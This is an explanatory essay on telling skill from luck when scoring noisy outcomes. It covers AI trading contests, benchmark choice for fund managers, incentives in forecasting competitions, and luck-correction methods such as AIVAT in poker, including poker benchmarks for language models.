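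Hundreds of trades can be weak evidence of skill if their results are correlated. If Qwen had made 800 independent trades of equal size, a win rate of 53.5% would have been two standard errors above chance. But trades that bet on the dollar in the same week tend to win or lose together. If each pair of trades had a correlation of 0.05, 800 trades would provide as much information as 800/(1 + 799 × 0.05), or about 20, independent ones.

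HKU Business School acknowledges that six weeks of trading is not a definitive measure of investment ability. It also reports that the models best at reasoning were not necessarily the best traders. The contest cannot show whether better reasoning leads to better trading, because a ranking determined mostly by luck would differ from almost any other ranking.

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup Nof1, showed how quickly a lead can disappear. According to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, six models each received $10,000 on October 18, 2025 and traded for 17 days. About nine days in, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated random trading in the same cryptocurrencies with similar leverage, and about 10% of the simulations matched the leader's profit. If six independent traders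 each have a 10% chance of matching it, the chance that at least one does is 47%. *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, from ForkLog, reports that DeepSeek finished with $10,489 and Qwen with $12,231. The other four lost at least 40% of their money.

Contests like these almost always produce at least one success to report. ThinkAdvisor cites a count of 11 trading arenas, all of which had at least one profitable model, although the median model made money in only two. *When Agents Trade* (2025) is more optimistic, reporting from its own live test that language model agents can trade profitably and often beat buying and holding. But one of its agent designs lost 38.7% on Tesla shares with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each version was run only once, so the results can't show how much of that gap came from the models.

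Even the same model can get different results from one run to the next. In Wang's simulations, two runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, ended 5.2 points apart on average. That implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points per run. A tester would need over 40 runs of each of two models to detect a real two-point difference between them at two standard errors. Nobody can rerun a live market, and in simulations of past markets, a model's training data may include what happened. More runs over the same period also wouldn't remove the effect of luck specific to that period.

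Results do reveal large, repeated mistakes. In a later round of Alpha Arena, eight models traded US technology stocks in four two-week contests. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital. The founder of Nof1 told reporters that models trade too often, mistime their trades and misjudge how much to invest. Such losses recur with every trade, so they show up far sooner than a small advantage would.

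Detailed records can show where losses come from. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) analyzed about six months of trading by thousands of agents. Some 43% of positions moved at least 3% in the agent's favor within a day, but the agents closed about half of these at a loss. A mechanical rule for closing positions would have added 0.39% per position. Yet when T.J. gave leading models the same 416 recorded situations, their decisions did not differ significantly in quality.

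Public contests may also miss the best traders. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects that anyone whose AI trading strategy works will keep it secret. This fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, since others could copy a published strategy and compete away its profits.

### The benchmark as a hidden judgment

Rewarding excess returns still involves judgment, because someone has to choose the benchmark. Cochrane and Moskowitz point out that a fund can raise its returns by borrowing or by buying shares that swing more than the market, neither of which takes skill. A fair benchmark must allow for such risks, and economists disagree about which ones to include.

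The choice of benchmark can determine whether a manager looks good or bad. Between 1984 and 2006, the US stock market beat Treasury bills by about 7.7% a year, and value stocks beat growth stocks by about 4.8%. Suppose a fund beat Treasury bills by 12% a year, with a market slope of 1.3 and a value slope of 0.5.

| Benchmark | Calculation | Excess return per year |
|---|---|---|
| The market | 12 − 7.7 | 4.3% |
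| The market, adjusted for the fund's market slope | 12 − 1.3 × 7.7 | 2.0% |
| The same, also adjusted for value stocks | 12 − 1.3 × 7.7 − 0.5 × 4.8 | −0.4% |

The second row uses the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), in which only market risk earns a reward. Fama and French found that the choice of benchmark matters in real data too. When they repeated their simulation with the CAPM, the top funds seemed to show strong evidence of skill even after fees. Most of that evidence disappeared with the benchmarks that also adjust for company size and value.

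Any test of whether managers beat an efficient market also tests the model of what they should normally have earned, which economists call the joint hypothesis problem. If a fund keeps beating its benchmark, its manager may be skilled, or the benchmark may leave out a risk the fund takes. More years of returns make the estimate of the excess return more precise but do not settle which explanation is right.

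An outcome reward based on excess returns can therefore have its own bias, the b in the earlier comparison with reasoning grades. In the example, adjusting for value stocks changes the excess return by 2.4 points a year, nearly twice the 1.25% spread in skill that Fama and French estimated. They treat the higher return on value stocks as something any investor could have earned passively. Someone who thinks those stocks were underpriced might want to reward a manager who noticed early. Whoever designs the reward has to choose between these views, because returns alone don't show which is right.

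Managers can also exploit the choice. A manager whose bonus depends on beating the market could borrow to raise the fund's market slope to 1.3, which would have added about 2.3% a year over this period, after interest at the Treasury bill rate. Others could take a risk that rarely leads to a shortfall. Suppose a strategy beats its benchmark by 2% in 95% of years and falls 38% short in the other 5%. Its average excess return is zero, but it has a 60% chance of going ten years without a shortfall. Its excess return would then be the same every year, so its t-statistic for those ten years would be infinite.

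## Economic forecasters and prizes for the best forecast

Economists who forecast growth, inflation and interest rates often compete to be named the most accurate. The Wall Street Journal, for example, surveys a panel of them and publicly congratulates those whose forecasts came closest. This rewards outcomes, but a forecaster has to beat everyone else to win. That favors unusual forecasts, even though most of them miss, because a forecaster who agrees with the rest of the panel can hardly finish alone at the top.

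### Who predicts the surprises

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Fang used the Journal's survey to test whether the economists who foresaw surprises were good forecasters in general. A critical post on the investment site Daily Speculations describes the test, which covered mid-2002 to mid-2005. An outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the panel's average prediction. If the average prediction was 2% inflation, anything above 2.4% or below 1.6% was extreme. Denrell and Fang calculated how often each economist had made a similarly extreme forecast when the outcome was extreme.

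Economists who did better on this measure had larger errors overall, with a correlation of 0.53. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, adds that the analyst who correctly predicted six extreme events, more than anyone else, had the worst record, with forecasts that missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

Denrell and Fang explain the result with a model in which some forecasters overreact to what they learn. A simple version works as follows.

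1. Inflation averages 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Before each forecast, every economist gets a private signal of what inflation will be, and the signal's error also has a standard deviation of one point.
2. A signal of 4% could mean that inflation will be high or that the signal is wrong. Since both are equally variable, the best forecast is halfway between the usual 2% and the signal, or 3%.
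3. A careful economist makes that adjustment. An overreacting one simply reports 4%.
4. Inflation then turns out to be 4%, and journalists look for someone who saw it coming.

| | Careful | Overreacting |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error, all periods | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average squared error when inflation is 4% | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Chance of having forecast 4% or more when inflation is 4% | 2% | 50% |

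The overreacting economist's squared error is twice the other economist's in the long run but smaller in the period people remember. If the panel has equal numbers of both types, about 96% of the economists who predicted at least 4% are the overreacting type. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that "forecaster of the year" awards may therefore go to "a procession of cranks".

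Daily Speculations objects that the measure is statistically biased and that three years of old data is too little. The first objection seems weaker, because an economist who catches a surprise has a small error in that period, which on its own would lower their average error. The correlation can be positive only if the same economists make larger errors at other times. The short period is a more serious limitation because the whole panel faced the same few surprises.

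Denrell's example of a lucky winner is Sung Won Sohn, who made the most accurate forecast in the last period of the data by predicting high inflation when most of the panel expected it to be low. Sohn credited the forecast to a visit to a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

The Wall Street Journal has since congratulated Sohn and four other economists on their forecasts for 2024. This is weak evidence that Denrell was wrong about Sohn, because if 55 equally skilled economists competed every year, each would have an 85% chance of finishing in the top five at least once in 20 years.

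### Why honest forecasters lose

Honest forecasters who overreact are enough to produce Denrell and Fang's result. A prize can also lead good forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty gives the best expected score, but a forecaster who wants to win a contest cares only about the chance of scoring highest. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe.

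*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters. Ann believes a recession is 80% likely, and Ben reports 90%. If Ann reports 80%, she wins only if there is no recession, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports 95%, she wins whenever there is a recession, so her chance of winning rises to 80%. Her expected Brier score gets only slightly worse, from 0.16 to 0.1825.

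With three forecasters, the best one may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true chance of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses, even though her forecast is exactly right. She could raise her chance of winning to 50% by reporting 0% or 100%.

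Economists usually forecast a number, and the best strategy for winning a prize is then to choose a different number from most other forecasters. Suppose inflation is equally likely to be anywhere between 2% and 4%. If three economists all forecast 3%, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues point out that one of them could move slightly below the others and win almost half the time. Moving all the way to 2% would be a mistake in this small contest, because that forecast would win only if inflation were below 2.5%, a 25% chance.

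In a large panel, even that extreme forecast improves the chance of winning. If 55 economists all forecast 3%, each has a 1.8% chance. One who switches to 2% raises that chance to 25% but also quadruples their expected squared error. Real panels are more spread out, which reduces the advantage, but the prize still gives forecasters a reason to submit a less accurate forecast.

Some contestants openly plan for this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He modeled both the games and the other contestants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

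In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove that honesty isn't always the best strategy, even in a contest with many questions. Organizers often assume that it is. A forecaster who is far ahead can gain by making their reports less extreme than their beliefs, because this makes their total score less variable and protects the lead. They compare this to a sports team that slows the game down when it is winning.

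But the gain from such hedging can be very small. Suppose a forecaster knows that each event has a true chance of either 10% or 90%, while a single rival always says 50%. Over ten independent events, the better forecaster wins about 96% of the time by being honest and 99% by reporting 30% and 70% instead. Over 32 events, an honest forecaster wins more than 99.9% of the time, so hedging adds almost nothing. Monroe and colleagues also show that two rivals will report almost honestly if both are unsure enough about the outcomes and about each other's forecasts.

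These results make contest forecasts hard to use. Lichtendahl and Winkler suggest that a decision maker can correct for exaggeration, but this requires knowing each forecaster's strategy. A report of 70% could come from someone who is behind in the contest and believes 60%, or from someone who is ahead and believes 90%.

### A lottery instead of a winner

The simplest remedy is to pay every forecaster according to a proper score. Organizers often prefer a single prize because it attracts more publicity and is easier to pay out. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest of this kind can always make honesty strictly the best choice if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is to add chance. Each of n forecasters wins with probability

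1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, and good forecasts raise it. A forecaster cannot change the others' scores, so the only way to improve the expected chance of winning is to improve their own expected score, and honesty does that best. For Ann, who believes 80% and faces a rival at 90%, the two contests compare as follows.

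| Ann's report | Chance of winning if the top score wins | Chance of winning the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |

The lottery removes Ann's reason to exaggerate, but it also makes the prize depend much more on luck. In the contest between Alice, Bob and Charlie, Alice's chance of winning rises from zero to 38.7%, so a worse forecaster still wins most of the time. No forecaster can have a chance above 2/n, which is 3.6% in a panel of 55.

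With many questions, organizers can hold a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows. Frongillo and colleagues calculated how many independent events are enough to guarantee a nearly optimal choice. For a 95% chance of choosing a forecaster whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best among 55, their formulas give about 1,400 events if everyone is honest and the top score wins. With the lotteries, the figure is about 226,000. These are worst-case guarantees, so an actual contest might need fewer events, but a panel that answers four questions a quarter would take almost 90 years to reach 1,400.

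Holding a separate lottery for each question is also a problem in economics, because honesty is the best strategy only if forecasters believe the events are independent, and growth, unemployment and interest rates are clearly related. Witkowski and colleagues' basic lottery, which averages each forecaster's chances over all questions and draws one winner, still rewards honesty when events are related, but it limits each forecaster's chance of winning to at most 2/n, which is low.

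Frongillo and colleagues propose a compromise that permits small departures from honesty. Their method also picks the winner at random, but each forecaster's chance of winning changes gradually with the total scores, so a slight change in one report cannot decide the prize. The number of events it needs grows with the number of forecasters at about the same rate as in a contest where everyone reports honestly.

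### Are economists exaggerating or mistaken?

Economic forecasters seem to be too sure of themselves. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter, US forecasters assign probabilities to ranges of possible growth or inflation. Campbell and Moore, at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. This kind of overconfidence, in which the stated range of likely outcomes is too narrow, is called overprecision.

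A forecaster who says 53% on a yes-or-no question when the true chance is 23% adds 0.09 to their expected Brier score. Detecting an error of that size at two standard errors would take about 32 independent forecasts. Rewarding outcomes could therefore correct it fairly quickly, although forecasts by many economists for the same quarter are far from independent.

The forecasters' overconfidence depends on how far ahead they look. According to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024), the economist Marco Del Negro analyzed the survey's forecasts from 1982 to 2022. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that forecasters' stated uncertainty was on average in line with their actual errors up to a year ahead, but not beyond.

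Incentives could explain some of the overconfidence, since Lichtendahl and Winkler showed that competition can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. Mitchell and Pearce's *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* also found that independent forecasters on the Wall Street Journal's panel made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. An independent consultant may gain more clients from one spectacular success than a bank's economist. But independent forecasters may also use different methods or sincerely hold more unusual views.

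Prizes are a less convincing explanation for overprecision in the Philadelphia survey. Its respondents are anonymous (Clements, Rich and Tracy 2022, *Surveys of Professionals*), so a bold answer cannot win them publicity. Some may submit the same forecasts they publish elsewhere, which would restore the incentive. Even then, a contest for the closest number rewards forecasts far from the consensus, whereas overprecision means giving too narrow a range around a forecast. A desire to seem certain should also narrow the ranges given for the next few months, but stated uncertainty is about right there.

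Honest error fits the evidence better. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, notes that when people in general give ranges they are 90% sure of, the ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. According to the paper, people know that their knowledge is incomplete but do not know how to widen their estimates to reflect it.

Economists also seem to trust their own information too much. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, reached this conclusion by separating the part of forecast revisions due to public information from the rest. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that professionals revise their forecasts too much, which either overconfidence or strategy could explain. But the same forecasters overreact to some public information and underreact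 to other kinds. Existing theories of overconfidence and strategy could not explain this, but a different model of overconfident forecasters could.

Organizers need to change the prize if economists exaggerate to win it. But if economists are honestly mistaken, even the lottery would only get them to report their overconfident beliefs truthfully, and they would need regular feedback on their calibration to improve.

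### Which figure counts as the outcome

Economic forecasts are also difficult to score because the reported outcome can change. A share's closing price is normally final, but US statisticians publish three estimates of each quarter's GDP within about three months and revise the figure again later. Contest organizers have to choose which estimate to score forecasts against.

Baker (2026) explains in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* that the monthly US employment figures come from a survey of almost 120,000 businesses and government entities. The survey misses job losses at firms that have closed and job gains at firms too new to be in it, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects the figures once a year using unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly the whole workforce.

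| Year ending | Revision to job growth | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −598,000 | −50,000 |
| March 2025 | −898,000 | −75,000 |
| March 2026 (preliminary) | −79,000 | −7,000 |

Suppose the first figures for the year to March 2025 had shown growth of 150,000 jobs a month. An economist who predicted 140,000 would have beaten one who predicted 90,000. After the revision lowered the figure to 75,000, the second economist would have won easily.

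Waiting for better data delays the reward. Berger's *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* (2026) notes that the final correction for March 2026 is not due until February 2027. The day before the preliminary estimate came out, Berger thought it was more likely to be positive than negative, but it was negative. Econbrowser's *So Much for the Manufacturing Employment Renaissance* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the final downward revision to be smaller.

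First releases are available sooner, but their errors may not average out. According to Berger, the annual revisions were negative three years in a row before 2026. If forecasters can anticipate such errors, rewarding them based on first releases encourages them to predict the survey's mistakes as well as the economy. This may suit a bond trader, since markets react to the first release, but a central bank needs to know how many people actually have jobs. Organizers should therefore choose the release that fits the forecast's purpose and announce it before anyone submits a forecast, because choosing afterwards may determine who wins.

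## Poker: scoring decisions by expected value

Poker players can often calculate the odds of winning a hand because the cards come from a shuffled deck of known contents. Good players therefore judge a bet by its expected value, the average amount it would win or lose if repeated many times, and care less about who won the pot. Annie Duke, a retired professional player, uses the term "resulting" for judging a decision by its outcome, a habit Baron and Hershey found in their experiments. Wharton's *How to Learn from Wins and Losses and Other Lessons from Poker* reports Duke's warning that people who know the result feel they already know how good the decision was. The Waiter's Pad (2018) quotes Duke as saying that learning from outcomes is great in chess but terrible in poker and investing.

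Suppose a player stakes $100 against an opponent's $100 with an 80% chance of winning. The expected value of the bet is

0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = +$60.

The bet either wins or loses $100, so luck puts the result $40 above the expected value of $60 after a win and $160 below it after a loss. These deviations average to zero, since 0.8 × 40 and 0.2 × 160 are both 32, but the result still has a standard deviation of $80. A reward based on the outcome would punish this good bet one time in five, while a reward equal to the expected value would always be $60.

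In *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, Billings and Kan express the same calculation as the chance of winning times the pot, minus the amount invested, which here is 0.8 × $200 − $100. Counting the remaining cards gives the chance of winning. In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and everyone shares up to five face-up cards, with rounds of betting between deals. When two players have shown their hands and one shared card is still to come, 44 cards remain. If 11 of them would win the pot for one player, that player has a 25% chance of winning.

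### Judging a play with all the cards face up

This calculation uses both players' cards, but each player sees only their own when deciding. Suppose a player has an 80% chance of winning if the opponent is bluffing and a 20% chance otherwise, and this opponent bluffs a quarter of the time. The player's overall chance of winning is 35%, so an even $100 bet loses $30 on average. If the opponent is bluffing, the calculation makes the same bet look like it wins $60 on average.

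A fair score has to remove luck without penalizing players for not knowing what they could not have known. An earlier tool by Billings and Kan did not meet this standard, because it compared each decision with the best one for a player who could see every card. By that measure, someone with the second-best possible hand should fold whenever the opponent holds the best one. Billings and Kan found that the tool did not reliably predict future results, and it never came into regular use.

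### Dealing the same cards twice

The simplest way to reduce the effect of luck is to play every deal twice, with the players swapping seats the second time. Both then get the same good and bad cards, so much of the luck cancels out. This is called duplicate play, and bridge tournaments use it too.

Replaying the same cards works well for computer programs, which can forget the first round, but human players would recognize the cards. Davidson, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Baseline*, describe a tournament that avoided this problem by putting teammates in different seats at different tables. For 72 hands at each of six tables, the organizers had to arrange 432 decks in advance. When someone turned over a card too early at one table, the organizers had to discard that hand at all six. The method also measures the team rather than its individual members.

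Some luck remains even in matches between programs. If one program folds and the other plays on with the same cards, the cards that follow affect only the second program's result.

Davidson and colleagues proposed a simpler version for larger games. A computer program plays against copies of itself with the real players' cards, and its result in each seat shows how lucky that seat was. The evaluator scales this result by how closely it tracks the real players' results, then subtracts it from the real player's result in that seat. In a game where one player's gain is another's loss, the program's average result over all seats is zero, so the subtraction doesn't favor anyone in the long run.

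### Scoring a hand that lost

Billings and Kan's next tool, DIVAT, scores the decisions in a single hand of two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. It calculates how two straightforward players, who never bluff or set traps, would have bet with the same cards. A player who departs from this baseline gains or loses points according to how the extra or missing bets changed their expected winnings.

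In their example, Alfred has an ace and a king, and Betty has a seven and a six. The first four shared cards give Alfred a pair of kings, and 40 of the 44 remaining cards would win him the hand. The last card is a four, which gives Betty a straight. Alfred loses 11 small bets, the unit of betting in this game.

| Stage | Effect of the cards on Alfred | Score for the players' decisions |
|---|---|---|
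| Private cards | +0.21 | +0.03 |
| First three shared cards | +0.96 | +0.52 |
| Fourth shared card | +1.45 | +0.64 |
| Last shared card | −12.73 | 0.00 |

Alfred's decisions score about 1.2 small bets better than Betty's, although Alfred lost the hand. He gets no penalty for betting after the last card, because a sensible player with those cards would also have bet.

DIVAT ignores much of the context, such as what earlier bets revealed, but does so equally for both players. Billings, Kan and three colleagues later proved that its average matches the players' true long-run winnings. White and Bowling report in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* that it needs about one-ninth as many hands as counting money.

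Writing DIVAT's rules took expert knowledge, and the rules apply to only one kind of poker. White and Bowling's method, MIVAT, learns from past hands how much each situation is worth. In a test on hands between a program and human players, MIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 58%, compared with 61% for DIVAT. It also works in games with more players or with bets of any size.

### How AIVAT corrects a result

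MIVAT corrects for the luck of the deal but not for players' random choices. Good poker players have to be unpredictable, so a program might bluff 30% of the time in a certain situation, and whether it bluffs in a particular hand is also luck. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) extended the correction to these choices.

AIVAT needs a formula or program, called a value estimate, that estimates how much a player can expect to win from any point in a hand.

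1. Start with the amount the player won or lost.
2. For each card dealt, average the value estimates for all the cards that could have come, weighted by their odds. Subtract the estimate for the card that did come, and add the difference to the result. A lucky card therefore lowers the score and an unlucky one raises it.
3. Do the same for each decision by a player whose strategy is known. The designers of a poker program can look up how often it would have chosen each action.
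4. Average over the private cards that the program could have held. Its opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way whatever they were. Each possible hand counts in proportion to how likely the program was to hold it and play it in the same way.

The opponent's decisions remain uncorrected unless the opponent's strategy is known too.

The value estimate is a matter of judgment, like a reasoning grade, but its errors cannot bias the score. Suppose a chance event has outcomes a with known odds p(a), and the estimated value after each is v(a). The average estimate is M = Σ p(a)v(a), and the correction after outcome a is M − v(a). The average correction is then

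Σ p(a)[M − v(a)] = M − M = 0.

This calculation does not require v to be accurate. The same proof works for several events, because each correction averages zero regardless of what happened earlier in the hand.

The $100 bet shows what happens with good and bad estimates.

| Estimated value after a win / after a loss | Score if the player wins | Score if the player loses | Average | Standard deviation |
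|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +$100 | −$100 | $60 | $80 |
| +$100 / −$100 (accurate) | +$60 | +$60 | $60 | $0 |
| +$50 / $0 (crude) | +$90 | −$60 | $60 | $60 |
| −$100 / +$100 (backwards) | +$140 | −$260 | $60 | $160 |

In the crude case, the average estimate is 0.8 × $50 = $40. After a win the score is $100 + $40 − $50 = $90, and after a loss it is −$100 + $40 − $0 = −$60. Even the backwards estimate gives the right average, though it doubles the noise.

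Baselines in reinforcement learning rely on the same principle. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that better value estimates reduce noise in AIVAT and in a related method for computing poker strategies. The correction can therefore help with training as well as evaluation.

AIVAT removes more noise when its estimates are more accurate. Burch and colleagues first tried it on Leduc hold'em, a miniature game with one private card per player. With nearly perfect estimates and one known strategy, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8%. The reduction was only 75% against an opponent who called or raised at random, because the estimates assumed a much better player. In no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to all their chips, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68% in play between two programs, compared with 39% for the best earlier combination of methods.

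### Matches in which the correction mattered

Professional players measure win rates in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's win rate at around 5.

In late 2016, the program DeepStack played 44,852 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against 33 professionals. It won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% confidence interval of ±22. After the AIVAT correction, the estimate was 48.6 ± 4. Burch and colleagues report that the correction reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so reaching the same conclusion would take about 1/44 as many hands (0.15² ≈ 1/44). The rounded intervals suggest a figure closer to 1/30.

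The uncorrected interval implies that a single hand has a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds. With that much noise, a professional who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands would need about 900,000 hands to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. If the correction cut the number of hands needed by a factor of 44, the professional would need about 20,000.

DeepStack's overall victory was clear without AIVAT, but its results against individual players were uncertain. Dmitry Lesnoy finished ahead of DeepStack by 8.7 ± 75 big blinds per 100 hands. After AIVAT's correction, DeepStack was ahead by 41 ± 14. Eleven players completed the planned 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat all of them on corrected scores, and ten of those wins were statistically significant.

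DeepStack also played 28 matches that each lasted until one side had no chips left, winning 14 and losing 14. Burch and colleagues used each side's share of the chips as the value estimate and estimated DeepStack's chance of winning a match at 59%, with an interval of ±1.8 points. Reaching that precision by counting wins and losses would have taken about 3,000 matches.

The AIVAT correction reversed the apparent result for Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. In Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports a loss of 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands before the correction (standard error 8.8) and a win of 4.8 after it (standard error 2.5). Both figures are consistent with a modest true win rate,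 but only the corrected figure provides much evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents (p = 0.028 in a one-sided test).

Most of that improvement came from knowing Pluribus's strategy. Kim and Sandholm did not have access to it, and correcting only for the cards with White and Bowling's method reduced their standard error only slightly, from 8.8 to 8.5. Similarly, Brown and Sandholm could not use AIVAT to rank the human players, because nobody knows the exact probability with which a person would have bluffed.

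AIVAT is now a standard way to test language models at poker. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against a superhuman program. In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-4 lost 136. GPT-5.4 lost 17.8, but the error margins of 3 to 4 points were too large to show whether it was better or worse than GPT-5.3. The corrected score also depends on the opponent. Provost and colleagues point out that their program doesn't adapt to other players, so a model loses nothing by playing predictably, even though a human expert could exploit that.

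Estimates differ on how far AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed. Provost and colleagues say it needs a tenth as many, while *PokerSkill* (2026), which used the same benchmark, reports that its 5,000 hands gave a result as precise as about 150,000 uncorrected hands would.

### Choosing the estimate or the stopping point afterwards

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that the value estimate does not depend on how the hand turned out. Kim and Sandholm violated this assumption by fitting value estimates to the recorded Pluribus hands, choosing those that made the scores vary as little as possible. All 14 participants then appeared to have won more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because their winnings and losses must sum to zero. They could also fit estimates to "prove", with overwhelming statistical significance, that every participant had won or that every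 participant had lost.

Suppose the player loses the $100 bet, and an evaluator who wants a good score then sets the estimates at $0 after a win and −$1,000 after a loss. The average estimate is −$200, so the correction is −$200 + $1,000 = +$800, which raises the score for the lost bet from −$100 to +$700. The same estimates would have lowered the score by $200 if the player had won, but the evaluator would then have chosen different ones. Kim and Sandholm conclude that evaluators must set the value estimate before seeing the data.

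Their second proposal is to give less weight to hands whose value estimates are uncertain. This reduced the number of hands needed by 43% compared with a version of their own method that was noisier than the uncorrected results, but by only about 27% compared with the uncorrected results. Unequal weights can also introduce bias if hands with uncertain estimates tend to have better or worse results than others.

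Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, relax the rule that the value estimate must be fixed in advance. The estimate can be updated during a match, as long as the correction for each hand uses only earlier hands. The average correction is then still zero.

Stopping a match at a favorable moment can also bias the result. An evaluator who checks an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every hand has many chances to stop during a lucky streak. In a simulated ranking of equally good players, stopping at the first favorable interval produced a false winner 61% of the time. To avoid this, Li and colleagues use confidence sequences, wider intervals designed to remain valid however often someone checks them.

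In 15 test runs with language models, estimating the win rate to within one big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands with uncorrected results as with corrected ones. That is a loose target, equal to 100 big blinds per 100 hands, or 20 times a strong professional's win rate. The guarantee is also only approximate for short matches. In resampling tests, the intervals for corrected scores missed the true value about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With a stricter method, which must allow for the largest possible win or loss, the correction reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of only about 1.4.

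### What changes without a known deck

Investors can calculate expected values too, but they have to estimate the odds themselves. A fund manager who loses $100 on an even-money bet might say that the bet had an 80% chance of success and was worth +$60. If the true chance was 45%, it was worth −$10. A poker player can settle such a dispute by counting the remaining cards, but an investor's 80% is an opinion, so scoring the bet means judging the reasoning behind that estimate.

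Wrong odds bias AIVAT's scores, though bad value estimates do not. Suppose an evaluator of the $100 poker bet thinks the chance of winning is 70% when it is 80%. With accurate values for a win and a loss, the average estimate is $40, so the corrected score is $40 whether the bet wins or loses. This score has no noise, but it is $20 too low, and playing more hands will not reveal the error. In general, the bias equals the error in the probability of winning times the difference in estimated value between the two outcomes.

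In markets, correcting for luck can also remove the skill that the correction is supposed to measure. Suppose a manager buys shares that will gain 5% if the central bank cuts interest rates and lose 5% if it doesn't. The manager has worked out through research that the chance of a cut is 60%, so the shares have an expected gain of 1%. An evaluator who puts the chance at 50% treats the whole gain or loss as luck, so the manager's corrected score is always zero.

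No poker player can predict the next card from a well-shuffled deck better than the odds allow, so removing that card's effect on a player's results removes only luck. Forecasters, however, are valuable because they know the odds better than other people. To give them full credit, an evaluator would need odds at least as accurate as theirs. Odds derived from market prices are not accurate enough when the forecaster knows more than the market.

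The same obstacle applies to probability forecasts, since anyone who knew the true chance of an event would not need a forecaster. If a stock were known to have a 52% chance of rising, a scorer could calculate the expected Brier score of any forecast without waiting for the outcome. One forecast would then be enough to distinguish someone who says 52% from someone who says 50%, which otherwise takes about 10,000 rounds.

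Share prices also move because other people decide to buy and sell. AIVAT does not correct for the poker equivalent, which is the decisions of opponents with unknown strategies.

Investors can subtract a benchmark return, which resembles the method of Davidson and colleagues. A passive portfolio is exposed to the same market as the manager's portfolio, just as their program plays the same cards as the real players. Subtracting the benchmark removes luck that affects the whole market, but not luck specific to one company, such as a failed drug trial or a factory fire.

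How much this helps depends on how diversified the investments are. Suppose the market's annual return has a standard deviation of 16% and each investment below moves one for one with the market.

| | Specific risk | Total risk | Reduction from subtracting the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified fund | 4% | 16.5% | 76% |
| Single stock | 25% | 29.7% | 16% |

For the fund, the reduction in noise is nearly as large as AIVAT's in the DeepStack match. But a manager with an information ratio of 0.5 still needs 16 years to show skill, because that ratio uses excess returns and so already reflects the reduction. For the single stock, most of the noise remains.

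The rules of the game guarantee that the card-playing program's average result is zero, but nobody knows the market benchmark's true average return. A comparison of two managers who take the same market risk over the same period is still fair because the market's return affects both equally. If their risks differ, the comparison again depends on the choice of benchmark.

Simulated markets are an exception because their designers choose the odds and can replay the same random events. Davidson and colleagues reduced the noise in a simulated advertising auction this way. A developer could do the same when training a model, but the model would learn to predict the simulation, which may differ from a real market.

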